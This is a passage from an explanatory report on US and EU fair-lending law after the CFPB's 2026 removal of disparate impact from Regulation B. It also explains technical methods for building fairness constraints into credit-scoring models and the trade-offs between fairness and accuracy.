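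Neither statute expressly requires a lender to search for alternatives, and under HUD's rule the plaintiff has to prove that one exists. But an expert with the lender's data can train thousands of models in a few days, so a lender that has not searched risks having the plaintiff find a better model first. As late as January 2025, the CFPB also reported that its examiners had told card lenders to look for less discriminatory versions of their scoring models.

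### The rule of April 2026

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a final rule that removed disparate impact from Regulation B. The rule took effect on July 21. The regulation now states that ECOA does not provide for the "effects test", its name for disparate impact. A neutral criterion can still break the law if it works as a proxy and someone designed or applied it intending to favor or disfavor people by race.

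The Bureau's main argument is that ECOA lacks the kind of wording that has led the Supreme Court to allow disparate-impact claims under other statutes. The Court has allowed these claims when a statute refers to the consequences of an action and not only to the actor's state of mind. The Fair Housing Act, for instance, makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and a home can become unavailable whatever anyone intended. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original Regulation B, had based the effects test on congressional committee reports instead of ECOA's text.

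The opponents' best reply also comes from the Fair Housing Act. Its section on lending lacks the phrase too, and forbids lenders to discriminate "because of race", much as ECOA does. Yet in *Inclusive Communities* (2015) the Supreme Court held that this section also supports disparate-impact claims. The CFPB answers that the section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The Bureau finds no similar exemption in ECOA. The difference is real but a narrow basis for the whole rule, particularly as the Bureau itself complains that the Court hardly explained its reading of the lending section.

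Opponents also pointed to ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional. This suggests that some violations are unintentional. The Bureau replied that the provision may refer to degrees of intent, such as recklessness. A 1976 Senate report is harder to dismiss, because it stated that courts were free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices and named *Griggs* as a guide. The Bureau accepts that the report points towards disparate impact but gives it little weight compared with the text of the statute.

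Lower courts have not settled whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, allowed one in 1982. The Fifth Circuit did the same in 1987, but the Supreme Court later vacated that decision on other grounds. Two other appeals courts assumed that such claims were possible without deciding the question.

The Bureau fears that the threat of liability will lead lenders to study the results of their policies by race and adjust the policies to balance those results, which it considers close to the racial discrimination that the Constitution forbids. Some opponents replied that the Bureau had given no example of a lender doing this, and that approving one applicant does not require refusing another. Opponents of the change, including state attorneys general, wrote most of the roughly 64,500 comments. Many argued that intent is especially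 hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision.

The Bureau expects lenders to save money on testing models, documenting business needs and evaluating alternatives, but says it lacks the data to estimate how much. It also concedes that some consumers may be more likely to be refused or to pay higher prices. It thinks the Fair Housing Act and state laws will limit both effects.

Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts have had to interpret statutes without deferring to the agency in charge, so a borrower can still bring a disparate-impact claim under ECOA and ask a judge to reject the Bureau's reading. But ECOA protects a creditor that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Lenders will probably rely on that protection for models they use while the 2026 rule stands.

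### Special purpose credit programs

The same rule ended the main way a commercial lender could openly consider race. ECOA allows special purpose credit programs, which extend credit to people who would otherwise struggle to get it. For example, under the old regulation, a bank could offer business loans only to Black owners if it had a written plan showing that they would probably be refused or offered worse terms under its usual standards. It could then ask applicants their race to check their eligibility.

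For-profit lenders may no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for credit programs for underserved groups. They may still use another protected characteristic, such as religion, but only with evidence that each borrower would have been refused credit because of it, which is very hard to show. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, concludes that the CFPB's rule practically eliminates these for-profit programs. In June the agency also rescinded its earlier guidance on setting up such programs, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026).

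Loans made under the old rules remain protected, and the new ban does not cover nonprofits' own programs. The Bureau suggests that banks redesign their programs around economic disadvantage, and it believes few such programs exist. A redesigned program's reach would depend on how closely race and income overlap among the people the original was meant to serve.

### The lawsuits

The first of two suits by advocacy groups began in the District of Columbia on May 27, 2026. The plaintiffs are the National Fair Housing Alliance, the community group Rise Economy and two companies that work in fair lending compliance, BLDS and SolasAI. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026) says that BLDS does statistical analysis for lenders and others, and that SolasAI develops software. Both companies stand to lose business if lenders stop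 testing for disparate impact.

The fair lending groups argue that the rule contradicts ECOA, exceeds the Bureau's authority, is arbitrary, and was issued without following the required procedures. They also argue that the rule is invalid because of how the Bureau's acting director was appointed, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule eliminating disparate-impact* (2026). A court could strike down the rule on that last ground without ruling on disparate impact.

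The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. Under the schedule Judge Beryl Howell set, the plaintiffs' next filing is due on December 22, 2026, and the last written arguments are due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). Consumer Finance Monitor predicts an appeal whoever wins, and says the Supreme Court's conservative majority may well agree with the Bureau. The D.C. Circuit, which would hear the appeal first, is one of the two courts that assumed ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, but it noted in the same 2006 decision that the Act lacks effects-based language.

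The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations filed the second suit in federal court in Massachusetts on October 29, 2026. They challenge the same three parts of the rule: the end of disparate impact, the limits on special purpose programs, and a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. Rouzer (2026) writes in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the old ban had stopped lenders from choosing not to open branches or advertise in Black communities. The new ban covers only words and images.

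### What still applies to lenders

The Bureau's rule carried out an executive order of April 2025, in which President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". In the same order, he told the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces ECOA against many nonbank lenders, to review its pending disparate-impact cases. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact provisions for federally funded programs, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).

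Mortgage lenders can still be sued for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact rule. According to the NLIHC, a housing coalition, HUD would not replace the rule and would leave the standard to the courts. Plaintiffs could still sue, because HUD cannot repeal *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court decision that allows these claims. But they would lose the rule's wording on less discriminatory alternatives, and courts could disagree about whether an alternative must be equally effective or merely adequate.

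States can also act on their own. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. Its refinancing model had used the "cohort default rate", the share of a college's former students who default on their federal loans. A lender that uses this rate, like Upstart with its college test scores, assesses applicants partly by the people they studied with. The attorney general alleged that using the rate put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement required the company to set up testing and internal controls.

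California's housing discrimination law also covers discriminatory effects, including in home loans. A national lender that stopped testing because of the federal rule would therefore take a risk in some states, and it would still have to test its mortgage models everywhere.

### Race in training and testing

Suppose a lender trains two models on the same race-blind inputs. It trains the first only to predict default as accurately as possible. For the second, its engineers use estimates of borrowers' race during training to limit the gap in approvals between groups A and B, then delete the estimates. Neither model uses an applicant's race to produce a score, but the use of race in training changed the second model's weights.

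One view is that the second model treats nobody differently because of race. It applies one formula to everyone, so two applicants with the same finances get the same score. No applicant has a right to the first model's weights, since that model was only one of many the lender could have built. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The search for less discriminatory alternatives also makes little sense if a lender may not look at results by race.

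The opposing view depends on why the lender chose those weights. The second model will reject some applicants from group A whom the first would approve, because the engineers wanted a different racial outcome. *Ricci* supports this side too. New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, even though the city discarded the results for everybody.

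The timing of an adjustment may matter. New Haven's candidates had already studied for the exam and passed it, whereas a lender that adjusts a model before anyone applies is closer to an employer designing a test. Rescoring existing applications to improve the lender's numbers would be much more like what New Haven did. Courts have not yet settled how far this reasoning about employment applies to credit models.

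The 2026 rule makes the second model riskier outside mortgages. Under *Ricci*, an employer may take race-conscious action if it has a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. If ECOA does not impose that liability, a card issuer loses this justification under the Act and might have to rely on state law. The Bureau's new commentary also covers neutral criteria intentionally designed as proxies to *advantage* people by race. An applicant from group A could argue that a weight adjusted to raise group B's approvals fits that description. The lender would answer that giving less weight to an old payday loan does not turn it into a proxy for race. A mortgage lender could face a disparate impact claim if it leaves the gap alone and a disparate treatment claim if it trains the model to close it.

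Testing a finished model is safer, because measuring a gap doesn't change anyone's score. But when lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race for such tests, it declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. In the same document, it assumed that lenders would keep evaluating their policies to comply with fair lending laws.

### The European Union

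EU law is more explicit about using race to correct a model. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems may process data on racial or ethnic origin when they need it to detect and correct bias, subject to strict safeguards. EU data protection law otherwise restricts such data heavily, so few European lenders hold any. The Act also requires developers to examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, document how their systems work and design them so that people can oversee them. Lenders must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it.

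The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for credit scoring. European lenders still have to comply with a racial equality directive from 2000, which bans indirect discrimination in access to services. Under the directive, a neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

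## How is a fairness constraint built into a lending model?

A lender can change the training data, the training procedure or the decisions it makes from the finished scores. In the US, the choice depends partly on the law, because a lender may not use race to score an applicant, and adjusting finished scores usually requires knowing the applicant's race. Changing the training data or procedure requires race, or an estimate of it, only while the lender is building the model.

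### Changing the training data

The simplest approach is to delete race and the inputs most closely correlated with it. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, used this as a baseline and proposed several alternatives. The best known is reweighing, which keeps every input and every record but changes how much each record counts in training. The weight of a record is:

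W = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group, outcome)

Each record's weight is the share of records that would have its group and outcome if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual share. In the example from the first section, groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, of whom 800 in A and 700 in B repay. Half of all applicants are in A and three-quarters of all applicants repay, so 37.5% of the records would be A repayers if group and repayment were unrelated. The actual share is 40%, so each A repayer gets a weight of 0.375 / 0.40, or about 0.94.

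| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 800 | 0.94 | 750 |
| A, defaulted | 200 | 1.25 | 250 |
| B, repaid | 700 | 1.07 | 750 |
| B, defaulted | 300 | 0.83 | 250 |

In the weighted data, both groups repay 75% of the time, but equal repayment rates in the training data don't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose the model has a single input, whether the applicant's income is high, and 800 applicants in A and 300 in B have high incomes. In both groups, 84% of high-income applicants and 64% of low-income applicants repay, which gives the same totals as before. A model trained on the weighted records would estimate these repayment rates at 82% and 67%. With a cut-off of 80%, the lender would approve everyone with a high income and nobody else, with or without reweighing, so it would approve 80% of A and 30% of B.

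*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) also found that reweighing often left a substantial gap between groups in tests on census, criminal justice and law school data.

Kamiran and Calders also tried changing the outcomes, a method they call massaging. In the example, a first model would rank all the borrowers. The lender would then relabel the 50 safest-looking defaulters in B as repayers and the 50 riskiest-looking repayers in A as defaulters, so that each group had 750 repayers. This makes some sense if the labels are a biased loan officer's past decisions, but if they are real repayment records, the lender would train its model on outcomes it knows are false.

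### Penalties and constraints

A training algorithm adjusts a model to make its loss, a measure of prediction error, as small as possible. A lender can add the gap between groups to the quantity that the algorithm minimizes:

total = prediction loss + λ × group gap

The number λ sets how much the approval gap counts toward the total. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.500 and an approval gap of 0.16, and another has a loss of 0.505 and a gap of 0.06. If λ is 0.01, the first model has the lower total, 0.5016 against 0.5056. If λ is 0.1, the second model has the lower total, 0.511 against 0.516.

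The lender can't tell in advance which λ will produce the gap it wants, so it has to train the model several times with different values. A hard constraint avoids this by setting the largest permitted gap directly. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a layer to the end of a neural network that replaces the raw outputs with the closest set of outputs whose group averages differ by at most 0.01. The paper tests this on predictions of loan default by small businesses, with rural firms and new firms as the protected groups. The layer uses group membership to adjust the outputs, so a lender that used this method for race would need each applicant's race at decision time.

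Approval rates are awkward to use in training. A rate changes only when someone crosses the cut-off, so a small change to the model usually leaves it exactly where it was, and the algorithm can't tell which direction would narrow the gap. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replaced the approval gap with a covariance that changes smoothly:

−c ≤ (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄) d(xᵢ) ≤ c

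Here zᵢ is 1 if applicant i belongs to group B and 0 otherwise, z̄ is the average of z, and d(xᵢ) is the applicant's distance above or below the cut-off. The lender chooses c, and a smaller c makes the constraint stricter. The distances depend only on the ordinary inputs, so the lender needs data on race to train the model but not to score an applicant.

With two groups of equal size, the covariance is a quarter of the difference between their average distances from the cut-off. Two groups can have the same average distance and very different approval rates. Suppose half of group A's applicants are 1 point above the cut-off and half are 1 point below, while a fifth of group B's are 4 points above and the rest are 1 point below. Both groups average zero, so the covariance is zero, but the lender approves 50% of A and only 20% of B. Zafar and colleagues describe the covariance as a proxy for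 the 80% rule. A lender that uses it still has to check the approval rates.

The lender can also reverse the problem by minimizing the covariance while keeping the loss within, say, 2% of the best achievable, instead of minimizing the loss while limiting the gap. This is close to the legal test for a less discriminatory alternative, which concerns how far the lender can reduce the disparity while still meeting its business need. The lender can also add constraints that prevent the new model from refusing particular applicants whom the old one would have approved.

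### Reductions

Agarwal and colleagues turned fair training into a series of ordinary training problems, hence the name "reductions". Their method works with any type of model that can learn from weighted records. It looks for the model with the lowest value of

error + λ × (gap − limit)

but it does not ask the lender to choose λ. The procedure raises λ for as long as the gap exceeds the limit:

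1. Train a model on the weighted records.
2. Measure how far its decisions exceed the limit.
3. Make it more costly to approve applicants from the group with too many approvals, and less costly to approve applicants from the other group.
4. Convert those costs into new weights and train again.

In the two-group example, suppose the procedure has reached a cost adjustment of 0.2. Repayers in group A and defaulters in group B then get a weight of 0.8, while defaulters in A and repayers in B get 1.2. These weights resemble those from reweighing, but reweighing calculates its weights once from the data, while the reductions method keeps changing them until the model's decisions satisfy the limit. If the adjustment has to rise above 1, training treats B's defaulters as people to approve and A's repayers as people to refuse.

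The method can enforce demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds, but not calibration, because calibration compares people who receive the same prediction, and that set of people changes whenever the model does.

It outputs a collection of models, and the lender picks one at random for each application. Averaging over several models gives a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than any one of them. In the income example, a lender could close most of the 50-point approval gap by approving everyone 80% of the time and only high-income applicants the other 20%. It would then approve 96% of A and 86% of B. But Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) object in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* that a refused applicant could keep applying until approved. In this example, a low-income applicant would have an 80% chance of approval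 at each attempt.

A lender that wants a single model can instead try a grid of penalty adjustments and keep the best result. This is practical for two groups, because demographic parity requires only one adjustment and equalized odds requires two. With four groups, they require three and six, and the grid becomes too large to search.

The limit applies to each group's difference from the overall average. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, warns that two groups on opposite sides of that average can therefore differ by up to twice the limit. A lender that wants a gap of at most 4 points should set the limit at 2. The gap can be even larger for new applicants, by a margin that is typically inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size in the training data. The margin for a group with 100 records is about ten times as wide as for one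 with 10,000, so the guarantee is weakest for small minorities.

### Adversarial debiasing

If a model can predict applicants' race from their scores, the scores contain information about race. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, used this fact to train two models together. The first predicts the outcome, and the second, called the adversary, predicts a protected attribute, such as race, from the first model's output. Training improves the adversary's predictions, but it also adjusts the first model to make those predictions less accurate.

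The adversary's inputs determine which fairness measure the method targets:

- For demographic parity, it receives only the score.
- For equalized odds, it receives the score and the true outcome, so it can gain only from information about race that the outcome does not already contain.
- For equal opportunity, it receives the scores of people who repaid and nobody else's.

At each step, training moves the first model's weights against the direction

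g − proj_h(g) − αh

where g is the gradient of the first model's loss and h is the gradient of the adversary's. Following g alone would improve the predictions. Subtracting its projection onto h removes the part of that improvement that would also help the adversary, and the last term actively increases the adversary's errors, with α setting how strongly.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the protected attribute. The ordinary model missed 45% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men. After debiasing, it missed 45% of the women and 43% of the men. The gap almost disappeared, mainly because the model got worse at recognizing high-earning men. If a lender's model behaved the same way, it would achieve equal opportunity by refusing more good applicants from the favoured group.

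The method is also hard to train. The first attempts ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds, and the researchers had to increase α gradually to fix this. They warn that poor settings make training diverge quickly. In a simulated example where the first model could see group membership, training gave membership a negative weight to cancel out what another input revealed about it. If the group were race, this would explicitly adjust each applicant's score by race, so a US lender has to keep race out of the first model's inputs and give it only to the training procedure. In *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing*, Upstart presents adversarial debiasing as its own way of finding less discriminatory alternatives.

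### Boosted trees

Adversarial debiasing suits neural networks, whose weights change a little at each training step. Many credit models are boosted trees instead. These add together many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Researchers have recently built fairness into the process of adding trees.

*OT-FairBoost* (2026) adds a constraint to LightGBM, a popular program for training boosted trees. The constraint uses optimal transport, which measures how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's whole distribution. In the example with zero covariance, scores would have to move an average of 1.2 points per applicant, so this measure detects a difference that Zafar and colleagues' constraint misses. The method can target demographic parity or equalized odds and handle more than two groups.

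*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) changes the record weights instead. In AdaBoost, an early form of boosting, each round gives more weight to the records that the model still gets wrong. The new method finds the set of weights closest to these that satisfies the fairness constraint, and trains the next tree on it. It then uses the original weights to decide how much that tree counts in the final model, which preserves the mathematical guarantee that the training loss keeps falling. However, each tree may do less to reduce the remaining errors because it was trained on the adjusted weights.

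Pangia, Sudjianto and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Alternative and Interpretable XGBoost Framework for Binary Classification*, used trees that split only once. The contribution of each input to the score is then easy to read, which helps a lender explain a refusal. The trees divide each input into ranges, or bins, and the method merges bins so that the input reveals as much as possible about default and as little as possible about group. It measures both with the information value:

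IV = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For default, pᵢ is the share of defaulters in bin i and qᵢ is the share of repayers in that bin. For group, they are the shares of the protected group and the comparison group. In the earlier example, income (high or low) has an information value of 0.29 for default and 1.12 for group, so it predicts group far better than it predicts default. The researchers tested their method on simulated credit data and on criminal records, so its performance on real loans is unknown.

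### Adjusting the finished scores

A lender that already has a model can keep it unchanged and set a different cut-off for each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, worked out how to do this with the least loss to the lender.

Equal opportunity needs only two fixed cut-offs, one for each group. In the first section's table, the lender approved 87.5% of A's repayers and 75% of B's. It could lower B's cut-off until it approved 87.5% of B's repayers, or lower B's cut-off and raise A's until the two rates met in between. The best combination depends on how much the lender loses from a default and earns from a repaid loan.

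Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because approval rates must match among defaulters as well as repayers, and there may be no pair of cut-offs that achieves both. Hardt and colleagues therefore make some decisions at random. Suppose the lender has only the approve-or-refuse decisions from that table, which approve 30% of A's defaulters and 25% of B's. If a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, its best option is to refuse 14% of the A applicants it would have approved, chosen at random, and approve 1% of the B applicants it would have refused, also chosen at random. The lender then approves about 75% of repayers and 26% of defaulters in each group. This satisfies equalized odds, but about 98 repayers in A lose loans they would have received, while only two in B gain one.

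Working from the full scores usually gives a better result than this, because the lender can limit randomization to applicants who score between two cut-offs. But the group with the least accurate scores still limits how accurate decisions can be for everyone. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because it gives the lender a reason to collect better data on that group. Until the lender does so, good applicants from the other group also face less accurate decisions.

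*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Srebro and co-authors, 2017) shows that correcting a finished model can be far worse than building the constraint into training. Tests by Agarwal and colleagues partly support this. Adjusting finished scores reliably removed the measured gap, but sometimes produced more errors than their own method. For a US lender, the greater obstacle is that setting different cut-offs by race is disparate treatment.

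### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Lenders often begin with a model's inputs. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US lenders test for discrimination. Most firms check whether each variable is intuitively connected to creditworthiness and whether it is highly correlated with a protected characteristic. Some keep red, yellow and green lists of variables that are banned, need more analysis or are safe to use. The riskiest models, such as those that approve or price loans, then go through a disparate impact review. Lenders vary widely in how they search for less discriminatory alternatives.

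One common method is to drop a variable, retrain the model and record the new AUC and adverse impact ratio (AIR). A model with 40 variables gives 40 alternative models, and dropping variables in pairs gives another 780. The lender might find that removing the age of an applicant's oldest account raises the AIR by 0.03 and barely changes the AUC, because other variables carry the same information about risk. But those other variables may also carry the same information about race, in which case dropping one variable does little to raise the AIR.

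The lender can also keep all the variables and change the training settings, such as the depth of the trees or the random numbers that start the process. Many different models can predict default almost equally well while approving different people, which is known as model multiplicity. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, because of this, a model with a disparate impact nearly always has a less discriminatory alternative. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) uses mortgage lending to illustrate a wider search, which compares different families of models as well as different versions within the same family.

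With 1,000 test applicants in each group, an adverse impact ratio of 0.79 has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way. If a lender searches several thousand candidate models, the one that looks fairest probably ranks first partly by chance, so the lender should measure its ratio again on applicants not used in the search.

Trying thousands of models can't show that no better one exists. Gillis and colleagues solve this problem for linear models, which add up weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total is high enough. They look for the model with

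the smallest group gap, subject to FNR ≤ FNR₀ + ε and FPR ≤ FPR₀ + ε

where FNR is the share of good applicants whom the model refuses, FPR is the share of defaulters whom it approves, and FNR₀ and FPR₀ are the rates of the lender's existing model. The lender or auditor sets ε, which is zero if the alternative must perform at least as well on both. The method assigns each applicant a variable that is 1 if the model makes a mistake about them and 0 if it does not. It can therefore count mistakes exactly, where Zafar and colleagues had to use a smooth approximation.

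Because these variables must be whole numbers, the problem is an integer program. A solver divides the possible models into branches and discards any branch that can't contain a model with a smaller gap than the best found so far. As it runs, it reports the smallest gap found and a lower bound on the gap of any linear model. The search is complete when the two are equal. If the solver runs out of time with a lower bound of 8 points and the lender's model has a gap of 9, the lender has still proved that no linear model would narrow the gap by more than 1 point on that data.

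Gillis and colleagues tried this in 18 audits, using three public datasets under several conditions. Two datasets recorded loan repayment and the third recorded income. The audits compared people with and without thin credit files in one dataset and men and women in the other two, so none of them tested race. The solver found a less discriminatory model in every audit and proved it had found the best linear one in 14.

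The largest loan dataset had 10,459 records from the credit-scoring company FICO. A standard logistic regression refused good applicants 13.9 percentage points more often in one group than in the other, and the alternative model cut this gap to 3.3 points. On separate test data, the gap fell from 10.2 points to 2.3. But the alternative model approved 12.6% of the defaulters there, compared with 11.6% for the logistic regression, so it no longer met the lender's requirement.

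The alternative narrowed the group gap on test data in 15 of the 18 audits, but it also approved a larger share of defaulters than the original model in 15 of the 18. In the worst case, an audit of a German dataset with only 1,000 records, that share rose from 21% to 62%. A plaintiff who found an alternative this way would need to test it on new applicants before claiming that it served the lender's needs. A lender who proved this way that no alternative existed would have ruled out only linear models with the same inputs. A boosted tree or a new source of data might still do better.

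### The methods compared

In the table, "training" includes any use of race to choose between finished models. Any method that targets equal opportunity or equalized odds needs repayment records, which lenders don't have for the people they refused.

| Method | When race is needed | Fairness measure | How it can fail on new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Training | Demographic parity | Inputs linked to race keep approval rates apart |
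| Penalty on the group gap | Training | Whichever gap the lender penalizes | The gap widens if the mix of applicants changes |
| Covariance constraint | Training | Demographic parity, approximately | Average scores match but approval rates differ |
| Reductions | Training | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds | The gap exceeds the limit, especially for small groups |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | Demographic parity, equal opportunity or equalized odds | A weak adversary or unstable training leaves information about race in the scores |
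| Boosted trees with optimal transport | Training | Demographic parity or equalized odds | Score distributions that matched in training drift apart |
| Group-specific cut-offs | Both | Demographic parity or equal opportunity | The cut-offs become outdated when a group's scores or default rates change |
| Randomized adjustment | Both | Equalized odds | The approval and refusal probabilities become outdated, and identical applicants get different decisions |
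| Dropping variables and retuning | Training | Usually the AIR | The chosen model looked fairest partly by luck |
| Integer programming | Training | Equal opportunity or equalized odds | The alternative approves more defaulters than the original model |

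## Why would a fairness constraint cost accuracy, and when would it cost nothing?

A fairness constraint only removes options from a lender. If the lender already has the most profitable policy for choosing borrowers, a constraint can only reduce its profit or leave it unchanged. But few lenders can be sure their policy is the most profitable, and researchers often measure accuracy instead of profit.

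### A worked example

Suppose groups A and B have 100 applicants each, and the lender can sort them into three bands by risk of default. A repaid loan earns 1 and a default loses 4, so lending pays when the risk is below 20%.

| Default risk | People in A | People in B | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 15% | 30 | 30 | 0.25 |
| 30% | 20 | 40 | −0.50 |

The lender earns the most by approving the first two bands, which gives an adverse impact ratio (AIR) of 0.75. To approve both groups at the same rate, it can reject 20 people from group A's middle band or approve 20 from group B's riskiest band.

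| Policy | Approved in A | Approved in B | AIR | Profit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the first two bands | 80 | 60 | 0.75 | 75 | 72.5% |
| Reject 20 of A's middle band | 60 | 60 | 1 | 70 | 65.5% |
| Accept 20 of B's riskiest band | 80 | 80 | 1 | 65 | 76.5% |
| Approve everyone | 100 | 100 | 1 | 45 | 84.5% |

Accepting 20 more people from B costs the lender 10 but raises accuracy, because 14 of the 20 repay. Accuracy counts a refused repayer and an approved defaulter as one mistake each, but the defaulter costs the lender four times as much. A lender that cared only about accuracy would approve anyone with a risk below 50%, which here means everyone. The AUC is the same under all these policies because the lender changes only its decisions, not its risk estimates. A study that reports only accuracy or AUC can therefore miss a loss of profit.

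A lender may also struggle to defend a disparity in court just by showing that it is profitable. Coots and colleagues note that creditworthiness is the only business objective US courts have accepted as a justification for disparities in lending.

In this example, rejecting more people from the favoured group, A, equalizes approval rates with the smallest loss of accuracy. Each rejection from A's middle band loses 0.25 correct decisions on average, and each approval from B's riskiest band loses 0.50. Twenty people in A lose a loan without anyone in B gaining one. This result would satisfy a law or policy that requires only equal approval rates.

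Which option costs less depends on the loss from a default and the sizes of the groups. If a default lost 3 instead of 4, rejecting someone from A would cost 0.40 and approving an extra person from B only 0.20. If the loss stayed at 4 but A had 400 people and B had 100, in the same proportions, the lender would have to reject 80 people from A, at a cost of 20, or accept 20 from B, at a cost of 10. When the disadvantaged group is a small minority, a profit-seeking lender will more often equalize by approving more of its members. Either policy treats people with the same risk differently by group, so a US lender could not apply it directly.

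Equalizing accuracy can also make one group worse off without helping the other. Balashankar and Lees, in *The need for transparent demographic group trade-offs in Credit Risk*, used a German dataset of 1,000 people labelled as good or bad credit risks, and divided them by age, gender and marital status. Their models' best accuracy was 91% for older men and 73% for younger women. Strict equality would lower accuracy for the older men to 73% and leave it unchanged for the younger women. They suggest a model that lowers each group's best accuracy by about the same proportion, to 89% for the older men and 71.4% for the younger women. Most of the gap remains, and they argue that whoever chooses between such models should do so openly.

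### When the cost disappears

A fairness constraint can cost nothing if the lender's existing model was not the best available. Suppose the lender in the example had been too cautious, approving only the first band. It would have earned 60, with an AIR of 0.60. Adding the middle band would raise its profit to 75 and its AIR to 0.75, but the lender could have made that change without considering fairness. A study that compares a carefully tuned fair model with a poorly tuned ordinary one will therefore understate the cost of fairness.

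A second possibility is that another model performs just as well but makes mistakes on different people. When the lender approves the first two bands, it refuses 42 people who would have repaid, 14 in A and 28 in B. A model that combined the applicants' details differently might also refuse 42 repayers, but 21 in each group. If the number of defaulters approved in each group stayed the same, profit would still be 75 and accuracy 72.5%, but the AIR would be 67 / 73, or 0.92.

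According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, if a model is less accurate than the best possible one, another model must exist with similar accuracy but different predictions, though those predictions may not narrow the gap between racial groups.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, measured how much such models vary when only the random elements of training change. They used New York mortgage applications from 2017, with the lender's decision as the outcome, and two sets of census records, with income above $50,000 and employment as the outcomes. For each dataset, they drew samples of 3,000 people and retrained three common types of model thousands of times. The gap in approvals (or in positive predictions, for the census data) between white people and everyone else often differed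 by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst models, while accuracy almost always differed by less than five percentage points. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage data, where choosing the smallest gap could reduce accuracy by about 5%.

Real lenders should see less chance variation because they often train on hundreds of thousands of records. The mortgage result also measures agreement with past lending decisions, so it cannot show whether the fairer models predicted repayment equally well.

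Better data can also reduce the cost. Suppose bank account records let the lender divide B's riskiest band into 20 people with a 15% risk and 20 with a 45% risk. The lender can now approve the first 20 at a profit, which gives both groups 80 approvals and raises total profit from 75 to 80. If the records divide A's riskiest band in the same way, the lender also approves 10 more people there, which raises profit to 82.5 but lowers the AIR to 0.89. Whether new data closes the approval gap depends on which group's risk it clarifies most, and the simulations by Caro and colleagues showed that some data widens the gap.

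More records on the group whose outcomes are hardest for a model to learn can also help. In the German data, Balashankar and Lees estimated that this group was older women, but the dataset had only 310 of them, compared with 548 young men. They recommend collecting more data on older women before accepting a trade-off between groups.

The last possibility is that the recorded outcomes are wrong. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a debate over whether the conflict between accuracy and fairness comes from real differences between groups or from labels biased against the disadvantaged group. Suppose a loan servicer gave late payers in A time to catch up but recorded late payers in B as defaulters at once. B's riskiest band might then have a recorded default rate of 30% and a true rate of 15%. Based on the records, a lender would expect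 to lose 10 by approving 20 of these people, when it would actually earn 5.

This argument applies only when the record is false. If unfairly high interest pushed a borrower into default, the default is unjust, but the lender still loses the money. The argument is stronger for models trained on past approvals. If the old decisions were biased, a model that corrects the bias will match them less often, and researchers will record the mismatch as lost accuracy.

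### How much room is there for a fairer model?

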